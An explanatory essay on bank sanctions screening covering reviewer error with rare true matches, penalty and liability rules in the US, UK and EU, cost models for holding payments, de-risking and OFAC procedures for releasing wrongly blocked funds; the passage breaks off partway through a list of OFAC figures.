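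People may also reject good advice. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) asked Londoners whether each of 160 pairs of photographs showed the same man. Sixteen pairs showed two different men. Participants answered once alone and again with the result from a face-recognition system that was right about every pair. The researchers had told them that the system was over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar tests. The advice made participants more accurate, but none got every pair right, because they kept overruling the system.

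One group of 54 people saw the system's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The groups were equally good at telling pairs that showed the same man from pairs that showed different men. But the second group became more inclined to answer "match", and so made more errors on the rare pairs that showed different men. People who saw the score could tell when it was close to the system's threshold, and they adjusted their confidence accordingly. This modestly supports showing reviewers the score behind an alert.

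Automation bias may be weaker among professionals than these figures suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks resembling their normal work, as they did in all four studies that found none.

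But reliable machines seem to encourage the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. At the imaginary bank, a program that recommended clearing every alert would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but a reviewer who learned to trust it would miss every listed person.

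### Experiments on rare targets

People miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, even when both are equally easy to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005 with research prompted by airport baggage screening. In later experiments, people missed about 10 per cent of targets when targets were common and 30 to 40 per cent when they were rare.

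*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated two possible causes of missed targets. One is sensitivity, or how well a person can tell a target from everything else. The other is the criterion, or how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. When targets were rare, sensitivity did not change significantly, but people wanted much more evidence. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, although smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and publication bias may have inflated the average. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices.

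To see what such a shift could do in a bank, suppose the bank has 10,000 false alerts and 9.5 correct ones, and a reviewer forms an impression of how strong each match is. For innocent customers, these impressions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For listed people, the curve has the same shape but an average of 2.

If the reviewer escalates every alert with an impression above 1, about 1,590 innocent customers go to level-2 review, and the reviewer wrongly clears 16 per cent of the listed people, or 1.5 of them. If the reviewer waits for an impression above 2, only about 230 innocent customers go to level 2, but the reviewer wrongly clears half of the listed people. The reviewer is equally good at telling the groups apart in both cases. Colleagues at level 2 will notice that they have about 1,360 fewer pointless cases to investigate, but nobody will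 immediately notice that three more listed people were cleared.

Targets in most of these experiments were far more common than listed people are in a bank's alerts. Few of the comparisons Caruso and colleagues collected used rates below 1 per cent. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from an airport-screening game with rarer targets. Players spotted illegal items in 92 per cent of cases when the items appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but in only 27 per cent when they appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

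Comparing a customer with a list entry is more like comparing a traveller with a passport photograph than searching a picture for a hidden object. Experiments on identity checks have also found that people miss a larger share of impostors when impostors are rarer. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of the impostors when half of the pairs showed impostors, and nearly half of them when only a tenth did.

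Experience did not solve the problem. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) asked about 700 people to compare 100 faces on video with passport photographs. The sample included 138 bar staff who checked IDs and 135 police officers, border guards and other security workers. All the groups accepted more impostors when impostors were rare, and professionals did not differ reliably from the others. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found that passport officers wrongly accepted 14 per cent of fraudulent photographs and did no better than students, although some individual officers were very accurate.

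In these identity checks the rare event was usually a mismatch, while a sanctions reviewer is looking for a rare match. This probably makes little difference, because when Weatherford and colleagues made genuine IDs rare instead, people were more likely to wrongly reject them.

The findings on feedback are harder to apply to a bank. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. Some image-classification experiments found no low-prevalence effect without feedback, and in a few of them participants began to count more borderline cases as the rare kind. A level-1 reviewer may get no feedback on cleared alerts, but if level 2 returns nearly every escalated alert as a false positive, the reviewer is regularly reminded how rare true matches are.

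Computer-security staff, whose alerts are also mostly false alarms, call a related problem "alert fatigue". *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes much of it to the same base-rate problem that banks face.

None of these experiments tested sanctions reviewers, and perhaps no public experiment has. A bank's reviewer compares written details, often has more than a few seconds, and may face consequences for a mistake. The experiments give a reason to expect that reviewers become too ready to clear alerts, but they are not a sound basis for estimating error rates at banks. Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving working reviewers the same alerts mixed with different shares of true matches.

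### What might reduce reviewers' errors

Airports test their screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a false image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. A bank could test its reviewers the same way by adding alerts for invented customers who match real sanctions-list entries.

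The best recent evidence comes from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T was present in a tenth of the 250 ordinary trials. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, scattered through the task or in a block in the middle. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials under both arrangements, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. Later experiments indicated that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and depended on how closely the targets in the added trials resembled those in the ordinary ones.

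For a bank, this suggests planting test alerts that resemble the matches reviewers get wrong, such as those with a missing middle name or a transliterated surname. Exact matches would probably teach reviewers little. It is unclear how many test alerts a bank would need. The scattered test trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. But adding 100 test alerts to the imaginary bank's 10,000 alerts would raise the share of correct alerts only from about 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, so listed people would still seem very rare.

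Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues found that bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. Weatherford and colleagues report that such bursts have not eliminated the bias in identity checks. At present a bank may learn of a missed match only by accident. Even if planted alerts don't improve anyone's judgement, they would let the bank estimate how many true matches its reviewers miss. If reviewers cleared 10 of 100 planted alerts, the bank could reasonably estimate that they miss between 6 and 17 per cent of similar matches.

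How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers make the same mistakes. If each misses 30 per cent of listed customers and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 9 per cent. But if the same features mislead both, as a missing middle name might, the second review adds little. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence from visual search as mixed: one study found that a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect, and another found no reduction. State Street's 45 payments went through an escalation and a further review, and all of them still passed.

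Level-2 reviewers normally see only the alerts that level 1 has escalated. They can spare an innocent customer a wrongful block, but they cannot catch a listed person whom level 1 has cleared. At TD Bank, level 1 never escalated the four alerts it dismissed, so level 2 could not correct them. Having a second person check every cleared alert would address this, but it would roughly double the cost.

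Slowing reviewers down may help with some mistakes. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. A bank could let reviewers reopen an alert they just cleared, which would cost almost nothing. But Weatherford and colleagues note that extra time to reconsider did not remove the bias in identity checks, where the problem is how much difference people will excuse.

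Making reviewers write a reason does not guarantee that they think about it. TD Bank's reviewer gave a reason that was wrong. More specific questions would probably work better, such as which listed date of birth conflicts with the customer's. There seem to be no experiments on this for sanctions alerts, and the nearest evidence concerns people who receive advice from a machine. *Trusting the Tool* cites findings that people rely on an AI less uncritically if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation, and that explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance unless they make its answer easy to check. Deciding first does not fully solve the problem, though. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice, and some still switched to a wrong one.

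Banks can also have a second person recheck a sample of cleared alerts. A small random sample is useful for estimating the rate of common errors, but it is unlikely to include the alert for a particular listed person. If TD Bank had rechecked a random 5 per cent of its cleared alerts, it would have had about a 19 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four wrong dismissals.

A targeted check would have done far better. TD Bank's rule about a matching first name, last name and one other field was simple enough for software to apply, so the bank could have sent every dismissal that broke the rule to a second person. That would have caught Lopez in February 2016. Bank of Scotland needed a different check, because its reviewer had identified the customer correctly but misread which government had lifted its sanctions. If the bank had required reviewers to check the official UK list before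 recording a customer as removed from it, the reviewer would probably have found the entry.

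## Who pays for each kind of error

A bank that lets a listed person's payment through can face a large fine, even for an honest mistake. If it stops an innocent person's payment, the law usually protects it from liability, so the customer bears most of the loss. Banks therefore have a financial reason to accept thousands of false alerts to avoid one missed match.

### Fines for letting a listed person through

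The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the statute behind most American sanctions. Its maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. OFAC raised the fixed sum to $377,700 in January 2025. The sum normally rises with inflation every year, but agencies are still using the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown prevented publication of the October 2025 price data, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*. Deliberate breaches are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and prison sentences of up to 20 years.

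Honest mistakes usually cost much less. Suppose the café owner's $6,000 payment had reached a coffee trader who really was on the SDN List. If OFAC did not consider the case egregious, its base penalty would be $3,000 if the bank had reported the breach voluntarily and $10,000 if it had not. In an egregious case, such as one where managers knew what was happening, those figures would be $188,850 and $377,700. OFAC then adjusts the penalty for factors such as the quality of the bank's compliance programme.

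In Britain the maximum penalty OFSI can impose is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. Since June 2022, OFSI has not had to prove that a firm knew or suspected it was breaching sanctions. In the Bank of Scotland case, OFSI set the penalty at £320,000, then halved it because the bank's parent had reported the breach promptly.

Discounts have since become less generous for firms that only report themselves. WilmerHale's *UK Financial Sanctions Compliance and Enforcement Update* (2026) describes a scheme, in effect since February 2026, under which a firm can get 30 per cent off for disclosure and cooperation, 20 per cent for an early full account, and 20 per cent for settling. A £320,000 penalty would fall to £224,000 with the first discount alone and to £96,000 with all three. OFSI also wants to raise the maximum penalty to £2 million or the full value of the breach.

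WilmerHale warns that heavier penalties and smaller discounts could discourage firms from reporting themselves. Most of OFSI's recent cases began with a firm's own report, so if a firm doesn't report a missed match, the authorities may never learn of it.

### Legal protection for stopping the wrong person

The American statute protects people from liability for anything "done or omitted in good faith" in complying with it. The Ninth Circuit's *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026) shows how far this protection extends.

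Mohammad Farshad Abdollah Nia was an Iranian citizen living in the United States. American banks may not serve people who ordinarily live in Iran, so Bank of America required customers with Iranian citizenship to prove periodically that they lived elsewhere. In April 2019 the bank wrote to Nia that one of his immigration forms would count as permanent proof. He sent it, but the bank treated it as temporary proof. In August the bank asked for new documents and repeated its mistake about the form, so he sent the same form again. The bank rejected it and asked for something else. Nia assumed this request was an error and ignored it. The bank closed his credit card account in October.

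Nia sued for discrimination. He argued that the statute protected only actions that the sanctions rules compelled, and that no rule compelled the bank to demand documents on the basis of citizenship. The judges held that the protection covered the policy because the bank had built it around the sanctions rules, and OFAC's guidance allowed banks to treat foreign customers as higher-risk. The mistake about the form made no difference, because nothing suggested that the bank had acted in bad faith. The bank had served 67,000 Iranian citizens since 2016, and the judges did not think seven customer complaints cast doubt on its motives.

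The judges also pointed out that OFAC had penalised banks for underusing citizenship data, and gave the example of TD Bank and its North Korean customers. American banks can thus be fined for neglecting a customer's citizenship, but the law protects them if they rely on it and make a mistake.

Nia's case did not involve a name match, but the same reasoning would probably protect a bank that froze a namesake's money because a reviewer misread a date of birth. The statute makes no exception for carelessness, though a customer could still argue that a bank that ignored obvious evidence was not acting in good faith. The protection has other gaps. The trial judge let Nia pursue a claim about the notice he had received, although Nia later dropped it. TransUnion was also held liable to Sandra Cortez. According to ASIS International's *Credit reporting agencies responsible for watch list errors*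 (2010), the company argued that it was only passing on OFAC's information, but the judges held it responsible for the accuracy of what it chose to report.

British law requires more of the bank. Under section 44 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, a firm has a defence if it reasonably believed that it was complying with sanctions. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *UniCredit Bank GmbH, London Branch v Celestial Aviation Services Ltd* (2026). Irish companies had leased aircraft to two Russian airlines. The lessors could claim money from UniCredit's London branch under letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay, if the airlines defaulted. After Britain extended its Russia sanctions in March 2022, the lessors ended the leases and demanded the money. UniCredit applied for licences and paid only once it had them. The lessors then claimed interest and legal costs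 for the delay.

The justices held that the sanctions had prohibited the payments until the licences arrived, which settled the appeal. They also interpreted section 44, because many other cases were likely to depend on it. In their view, a bank with a reasonable but mistaken belief has a defence against a claim for the debt, the interest and the costs of the lawsuit. If lower courts follow this, a British customer whose bank froze their money by mistake could lose the interest as well as the use of the money.

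The justices did not decide what makes a belief reasonable. The trial judge had found that UniCredit sincerely but unreasonably believed the sanctions applied. A bank that compared only names when it also had a conflicting date of birth might fail the same test. Stephenson Harwood's *Banking on protection* (2026) points out that the ruling also leaves unclear whether a creditor's time limit for suing over a debt keeps running while a bank withholds payment.

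The EU's rules treat the two errors more evenly. Regulation 269/2014, the main asset-freeze regulation for Russia, protects a firm from liability for freezing money in good faith unless someone proves that it was negligent. It also protects a firm that lets a listed person's transaction through if the firm did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules.

| | Letting a listed person through | Stopping the wrong person |
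|---|---|---|
| United States | Civil liability without proof of knowledge | Protected if the firm acted in good faith |
| United Kingdom | Civil liability without proof of knowledge | Protected if the firm reasonably believed it was complying |
| European Union | No liability if the firm had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach | Protected if the firm acted in good faith and was not negligent |

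Large banks usually operate under all three systems at once. A German bank with a New York branch may care more about OFAC than about the gentler European rule.

### When it pays to hold a payment

Suppose that a bank wants only to keep its own costs down and that correct decisions cost it nothing. Let p be the probability that a payment involves a listed person, C_FN the cost to the bank of releasing a payment that does (a false negative), and C_FP the cost to the bank of holding one that does not (a false positive).

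If the bank releases the payment, its expected cost is p × C_FN. If it holds the payment, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. It should therefore hold the payment if:

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Rearranging gives the cut-off, which is the lowest probability at which holding is worthwhile:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a review costs £20 and a missed match costs £320,000, the Bank of Scotland penalty before the discount. The cut-off is 20 ÷ 320,020, so the bank should hold any payment with more than about a 1 in 16,000 chance of involving a listed person. If the bank also had to compensate each wrongly delayed customer for a £1,000 loss, the cost of a false positive (C_FP) would rise to £1,020 and the cut-off to about 1 in 315.

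At the imaginary bank described earlier, about one alert in 1,050 was correct. Reviewing 10,000 false alerts costs the bank £200,000, and catching the 9.5 listed people avoids about £3 million in penalties, so the average alert is well worth holding if the bank pays only for the review. If it also had to cover a customer loss of £1,000 for each false alert, it would pay another £10 million, and holding the average alert would not be worthwhile.

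These figures are only illustrative. The £20 and the £1,000 are invented, and the result changes greatly with the assumptions.

| Assumption | C_FP | C_FN | Hold if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank pays only for the review | £20 | £320,000 | 1 in 16,001 |
| Bank also pays £1,000 to every delayed customer | £1,020 | £320,000 | 1 in 315 |
| Only one false alert in 50 causes a £1,000 loss, and the bank pays for it | £40 | £320,000 | 1 in 8,001 |
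| Only one missed match in ten comes to light | £20 | £32,000 | 1 in 1,601 |
| The penalty is spread over the 24 payments in the case | £20 | £13,333 | 1 in 668 |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, since many customers never notice an alert that a reviewer clears within minutes. It also suggests that a bank with a duty to compensate would still hold most of the same payments, but could save money by reviewing them faster.

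TD Bank's settlement gives a very different value for C_FN. The bank paid $115,005.04 for its North Korean accounts and the Lopez accounts together, or about $71 for each of the 1,624 transactions. If that were the whole cost of missing a true match and a review cost $25, the bank should hold a payment only if the chance of a true match was above 26 per cent. No large bank behaves like this, because an investigation also brings lawyers' fees, years of repair work and bad publicity, and a few penalties have been very large. BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014, though for deliberately hiding sanctioned parties.

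The formula leaves out several other things. A reviewer may clear a listed person after the bank has held the payment, which makes holding less useful. Each extra alert also lengthens the queue for everyone else and, if the experiments on rare targets apply to banks, makes reviewers more likely to dismiss correct alerts. Most importantly, a fine does not measure the harm a missed payment does. A £5,000 transfer that helps to buy a missile component could do far more than £320,000 of harm, while a pension payment of the same size that OFAC would have licensed anyway may do hardly any.

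### The "crying wolf" model

Economists have studied a similar imbalance in money-laundering rules, which require banks to report suspicious transactions to the authorities. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents a model in which heavy fines lead banks to report so much that their reports become useless.

In the model, a bank monitors a transaction at some cost and receives a high or low signal about whether it is money laundering. The signal is right more often than not. The bank then decides whether to file a report, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never fines it for reporting an innocent customer.

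Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent of transactions are money laundering and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. The chance of laundering is then about 1 in 12 after a high signal and 1 in 892 after a low one. If filing a report costs £20 and the government discovers all unreported laundering, the bank will report high signals once the fine exceeds £240. Above £17,840 it will report low signals too. Investigators then learn nothing new from a report, because every transaction produces one.

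Takáts concludes from this that fines should be just large enough to make banks monitor and report, and that the government could also charge banks a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative. A more surprising result is that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government would investigate more harmful laundering harder, so a bank would already be more likely to be fined for a transaction it didn't report. If the fine rose as well, the bank would report too much.

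Sanctions screening fits the model in one important respect, because American and British authorities fine firms for missed matches but not for false alerts. But most false alerts go to the bank's own reviewers rather than to sanctions offices, so any loss of information happens between the software and the reviewer. TD Bank's reviewers dismissed four correct alerts on the same customer, and no one at OFAC had seen them.

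The two fields also differ in what an outsider can check afterwards. Takáts assumes that nobody can reconstruct what the bank knew when it decided, which is plausible for a vague suspicion about a shopkeeper's deposits. A sanctions reviewer works from a name, a date of birth and a list entry, which can all stay on file. A regulator could therefore penalise only careless blocks, which would be fairer than charging the same fee for every alert. The model also understates the harm of excessive caution, because it concentrates on wasted investigation and lost information, whereas a false sanctions alert delays somebody's payment.

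The evidence for the model is mixed even for money laundering. Takáts found that in the United States, fines and reports rose while prosecutions fell, as the model predicts, but other changes in the same years could explain this. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections with banks that had not been inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Moderate pressure may therefore make banks more attentive without making them report indiscriminately. However, an inspection differs from a higher fine, and there seems to be no similar study of sanctions alerts.

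### Lawful customers whom firms turn away

A bank can avoid reviewing a customer's payments by refusing the customer. Suppose a charity that works in Syria pays its bank £300 a year in fees, and its payments set off 40 alerts a year. If each review costs £20, the bank loses £500 a year on the account, before considering the risk of a fine. It may close the account even if every payment is lawful.

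In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an American group that campaigns on charities' banking problems, published a survey of 305 US non-profit organisations that work abroad. Two-thirds had trouble with banking. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, affecting 37 per cent, while only 6 per cent had lost an account. Many organisations carried cash instead, which is more dangerous for their staff and harder for the authorities to trace. The survey covered financial access in general, so it does not show how much of the trouble came from sanctions.

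The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* of April 2023 examined the wider problem of "de-risking", which means dropping a whole category of customers instead of judging each one. It identified the most affected customers as small money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks with little business in dollars. It named profitability as the main reason, with reputation and unclear expectations from regulators among the others. This fits the charity example, in which the cost of the reviews alone made the account unprofitable. It also suggests that lower fines alone would not bring these customers back.

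The sanctions on the International Criminal Court show how hard it can be to tell over-compliance from obedience. By the end of 2025, the United States had put eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors on the SDN List over investigations involving Israeli and American nationals. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge listed in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

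These are American companies, and American law forbids them to serve a listed person. Guillou's case is therefore mostly delegated coercion working as the state intended, whatever one thinks of the decision to list him. But when a European bank closes a judge's account and the transaction has no American link, American law generally does not require the closure, and European law does not either. The bank has another reason to refuse the judge. The executive order behind the listings also allows the United States to list anyone who gives the judges material support, and a bank that loses access to dollars may not survive. In the formula, C_FP is the lost profit from one customer and C_FN is the loss of the whole bank, so even a tiny risk of being listed justifies a refusal.

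The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European firms to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The court's supporters have asked for it to cover these sanctions too, but the EU had not extended it by the end of 2025. Even if the EU does, a bank that fears the US Treasury more than its own regulator might find another reason to close the account.

### The case for treating the errors differently

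There are good reasons to punish a missed match more severely than a false alert. A bank can release a payment that it held by mistake, but it often cannot recover money that a listed person has already moved. Many false alerts also delay the customer by a few minutes at most. If a missed match does thousands of times more harm on average than a false alert, a rule that produces thousands of false alerts for each true match it catches may be reasonable.

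Strict liability also avoids disputes over what a bank knew. Thousands of employees may each hold a piece of the relevant information, and a rule that required proof of knowledge would reward the bank for keeping the pieces apart. The knowledge standard in the export rules described earlier gives firms a similar incentive.

Without legal protection, a bank could be sued for freezing money and fined for releasing it. Wealthy listed people can afford to sue, so a bank might be most reluctant to freeze the accounts the government cares about most. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly, finding that a bank could undermine the sanctions by paying out when it reasonably believed payment was unlawful. The court also thought Parliament had good reason to make the restrictions broad and leave exceptions to licensing officials, because a bank lacks an overall view.

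Stephenson Harwood calls this last assumption naive, since the officials probably learn about a transaction from the same people who apply for the licence. Even if the officials are better informed, they can correct only the cases that reach them. A person whose bank holds a payment for four days over a similar name has no use for a licence, because no sanction applies to them.

The arguments for protecting banks also do not justify making the customer bear the loss. A state that wants banks to screen broadly could compensate wrongly blocked customers itself, or require banks to contribute to a compensation fund, without exposing them to lawsuits from oligarchs. It could also copy the EU's exception for negligence, so that banks would remain protected after a reasonable mistake but not after ignoring a date of birth in their own files. There is no obvious evidence on whether the EU exception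 has reduced wrongful blocks. Few customers may know about it, and proving negligence requires access to the bank's records.

### What supervisors test

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has tested their screening software since 2022 with a tool that uses synthetic data, according to a speech by the FCA's Sarah Pritchard summarised by Regulation Tomorrow. Firms run the test names through their own systems, and the FCA checks which ones trigger an alert. According to another FCA speech, reproduced by AML Intelligence, the regulator then chose to visit firms that had missed what it expected them to detect. A firm that flagged far too many innocent people would not have been selected on that basis.

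The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of test alerts identified the right party when names matched the list exactly, and 75 per cent did when the spelling varied slightly. Some systems ignored one-word names by default, and others failed on long names or scored a name too low because it included a title. Several firms had to ask their software supplier why these failures had happened.

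A test of only listed names cannot measure how many innocent people a system stops, since software that flagged everyone would catch every name. The FCA could add 100,000 invented innocent customers with realistic names and count the alerts. It has not published such a figure.

The same document contains some of the best public evidence on how false alerts affect customers. Of the firms that screened automatically or repeatedly, 98 per cent had found no true match in a payment since 2022, and 95 per cent had found none among their clients. Unless these firms missed someone, every alert they raised in that time was false. Only 47 per cent of firms resolved payment alerts within one working day on average, and around a fifth took three to five days. At one retail bank, the screening system broke down and left thousands of payments in a queue.

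The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) warned that some systems were too sensitive and others not sensitive enough. It objected to the overly sensitive ones because their excessive alerts overloaded staff and increased the risk of errors, but it did not mention the customers whose payments were held up.

In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling, a British online bank, £28.96 million for two failures. Starling had discovered in January 2023 that its software had been comparing customers with only a fraction of the names on the sanctions list since 2017. It had also opened accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing with the FCA not to. The fine would have been £40.96 million if the bank had not settled. It was imposed for poor controls, so a bank can be fined heavily for software that might miss listed people, whether or not a particular payment broke the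 law. The case gives other banks a strong reason to screen more widely, and there is no comparable fine for screening too crudely.

New York's rules put pressure on individual managers. Since 2017, Part 504 of the state financial regulator's rules has required banks supervised by the regulator to maintain a filtering programme reasonably designed to stop payments that OFAC prohibits. They must test the matching method and threshold settings, and every April the board or a senior officer must certify that the programme complies. A manager who signs has much more reason to worry about missed matches than about false ones.

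European Banking Authority guidelines that have applied since 30 December 2025 come closest to treating the two errors equally. Under them, payment firms should avoid both settings so sensitive that they produce many false matches and settings so loose that they miss listed people. Like the FCA and New York, however, the authority sets no maximum false-positive rate.

A single maximum false-alert rate for all firms would be hard to justify, because a bank whose customers share a few common surnames will raise more false alerts than other banks. A maximum could also encourage firms to turn away people with those surnames. Publishing each firm's rate and the time it takes to clear an alert would carry less risk and should not cost much, since the FCA found that firms commonly track their false alerts already and report them to senior managers.

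### The EU's rule for instant payments

The EU has removed one kind of check for instant transfers in euros. Regulation 2024/886 requires banks to complete these transfers within ten seconds, at any hour. No human reviewer can investigate an alert in that time, so a false alert would usually lead the bank to reject the payment.

The regulation therefore moves the check from the payment to the customer. Each bank that offers instant transfers must compare its own customers with the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and immediately after a new listing takes effect. During the transfer, the two banks must not screen the payer or the payee against those lists again. These rules have applied in the euro area since 9 January 2025.

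Suppose Mr Rashad in Lyon receives 20 instant transfers a month. If every bank screened every payment, his name could set off 20 alerts, each at a bank that knew almost nothing about him. Under the new rule, only his own bank checks him. It has his date of birth and identity documents. Once it has established that he is not the Mr Rashid on the sanctions list, it does not need to check him again until his details or the list entry change. It can also run the check when no payment is waiting.

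The drawback is that a second bank can no longer catch the first one's mistake. If Mr Rashid opens an account under a variant spelling and his bank fails to recognise him, he can receive instant payments from anyone in the euro area. The EU accepted this risk, but it still requires member states to allow fines of at least 10 per cent of annual turnover for banks that neglect the daily check.

The rule covers only instant transfers in euros, so an alert can still stop an ordinary transfer to Istanbul. It also covers only the EU's own asset freezes. A French bank that does business in New York may still want to screen instant payments against the SDN List, and if Mr Rashad's name resembles an entry there, ten seconds is too short for anyone to establish that he is a different person.

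## How a wrongly blocked or listed person can appeal

A person whose money a bank has frozen may complain either that the bank has mistaken him for someone on a sanctions list or that he should not be on the list himself. A passport can often settle a case of mistaken identity, but a challenge to the listing may depend on intelligence reports that he will never see.

Usually the list is correct and the bank has misread it, but occasionally the state itself confuses two people. In January 2021 OFAC sanctioned a restaurant in Verona because its owner had the same name as Alessandro Bazzoni, a man OFAC linked to Venezuelan oil trading. A bank that froze the restaurant's money would have matched the list correctly, so only OFAC could correct the mistake. It removed the restaurant from the list at the end of March.

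### Releasing wrongly blocked money in the United States

Suppose the café owner's bank decides that the coffee trader in Istanbul is the listed company and blocks her $6,000. The trader then sends registration papers proving that it is a different firm.

Until 2024, OFAC's *Reporting and Procedures Regulations* (1997) let any party to a transaction request the release of funds that a bank had blocked through mistaken identity. The applicant described the payment and explained the mistake. If OFAC's director agreed, OFAC ordered the bank to return the money. The rule set no deadline, but it gave customers recourse when a bank would not admit its error.

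OFAC rewrote the procedure in an interim rule that took effect in August 2024. The new "compliance release" covers typing errors as well as mistaken identity, and any kind of property instead of only funds (Federal Register, 2024). But only the person or firm that blocked the property can now request a release, so the café owner can give the bank her documents but can't file the request herself.

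OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2024), the final rule, summarises objections that several people raised during the public consultation. Two wanted OFAC to keep the procedure open to every party. Another proposed a deadline for OFAC's answer, such as 30 days. One questioned whether OFAC had authority to make people ask its permission to release wrongly blocked funds. The emergency-powers statute lets the President block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. If a bank in Ohio freezes an American's rent payment to an American landlord because of a false match, it is hard to see what power OFAC has over the money.

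In a published answer, FAQ 1196, OFAC says that a bank can release blocked property without asking permission if it determines that no listed person ever had an interest in it. The bank must then file a report with OFAC within 10 business days, citing the FAQ where the form would normally call for a licence. TURBOFAC's *OFAC FAQ (Current) # 1196*, a commentary in a database for sanctions lawyers, describes this as the first time OFAC had allowed such releases without its own intervention. But one of the commenters recalled that a firm could previously withdraw a mistaken report and go ahead with the payment.

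This reply answers the objection for banks, but it does little to help a customer whose bank disagrees or does not respond. OFAC refused to reopen the compliance release to other parties because they can still apply for a specific licence, which is permission to do something that sanctions would otherwise forbid. The café owner therefore has to ask permission to recover money that the law never blocked, although her bank could release it without permission.

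OFAC warns in FAQ 1196 that a bank may face a civil penalty if it releases property in which a listed person has an interest. A bank with any doubt will therefore probably prefer to request a compliance release, because OFAC then checks the facts before the money moves. OFAC encourages banks to request one when needed, but it declined to set a deadline for its reviews because some take longer than others.

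The compliance release also covers only property that was never blockable. If a bank correctly froze a company's account because a listed person owned 60 per cent of the company, the company still needs a specific licence even after he has sold most of his shares.

FAQ 1196 tells customers to deal with the institution that blocked their property. When a payment passes through several banks, that institution may be a New York bank that was only forwarding the payment. The café owner has no account there, and its staff may refuse to discuss the payment with her.

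### What the customer hears, and how long the money stays frozen

OFAC tells banks that once they have confirmed a true match with the agency, "there is no reason not to explain that to the customer". This allows banks to explain but does not require them to. OFAC has stopped confirming matches, as described earlier, so it is unclear when a bank would now meet this condition.

Mondaq's *How to Release OFAC Blocked Funds*, a practitioner's guide, advises customers to find out first whether the bank blocked the payment or rejected it. It then advises asking in writing for the date, amount, parties and bank's reference number, though customers may not get every detail. OFAC suggests that people mistaken for a listed person give the firm a screenshot from OFAC's search tool and an official identity document that shows how they differ from that person. This works well if the customer knows which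 entry caused the match. Otherwise he has to search for his own name and guess which entry it was.

Bank staff may not know the quickest way to release the money either. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a chapter of the manual that American bank examiners use, says that property stays blocked until the target is removed from the list, the sanctions programme ends, or the customer obtains a licence. An employee relying on it would tell the café owner to apply for a licence, even though FAQ 1196 lets the bank release her money the same day.

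No official figure seems to exist for how long wrongful blocks last. According to Mondaq, even a straightforward case can take weeks or months if the request is unclear or poorly documented. OFAC warns licence applicants that when it is busy, they may have to wait just to receive a case number.

OFAC rejected another proposed deadline in the same rulemaking. OFAC can require banks to notify it of certain payments before processing them, and a commenter asked it to decide within a set period, such as 10 business days, whether each payment was blocked, so that banks could tell customers what to expect. OFAC replied that it might receive too many notifications, that each needed its own analysis, and that the risk of releasing blocked property outweighed the benefit of managing customers' expectations.

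The best available numbers come from a filing about paperwork. In OFAC's *Renewal of OMB Authorization No. 1505-0164*, the office estimates that each year it receives:

- about 58,800 reports of blocked property;
- 9,700 applications for the release of blocked funds;
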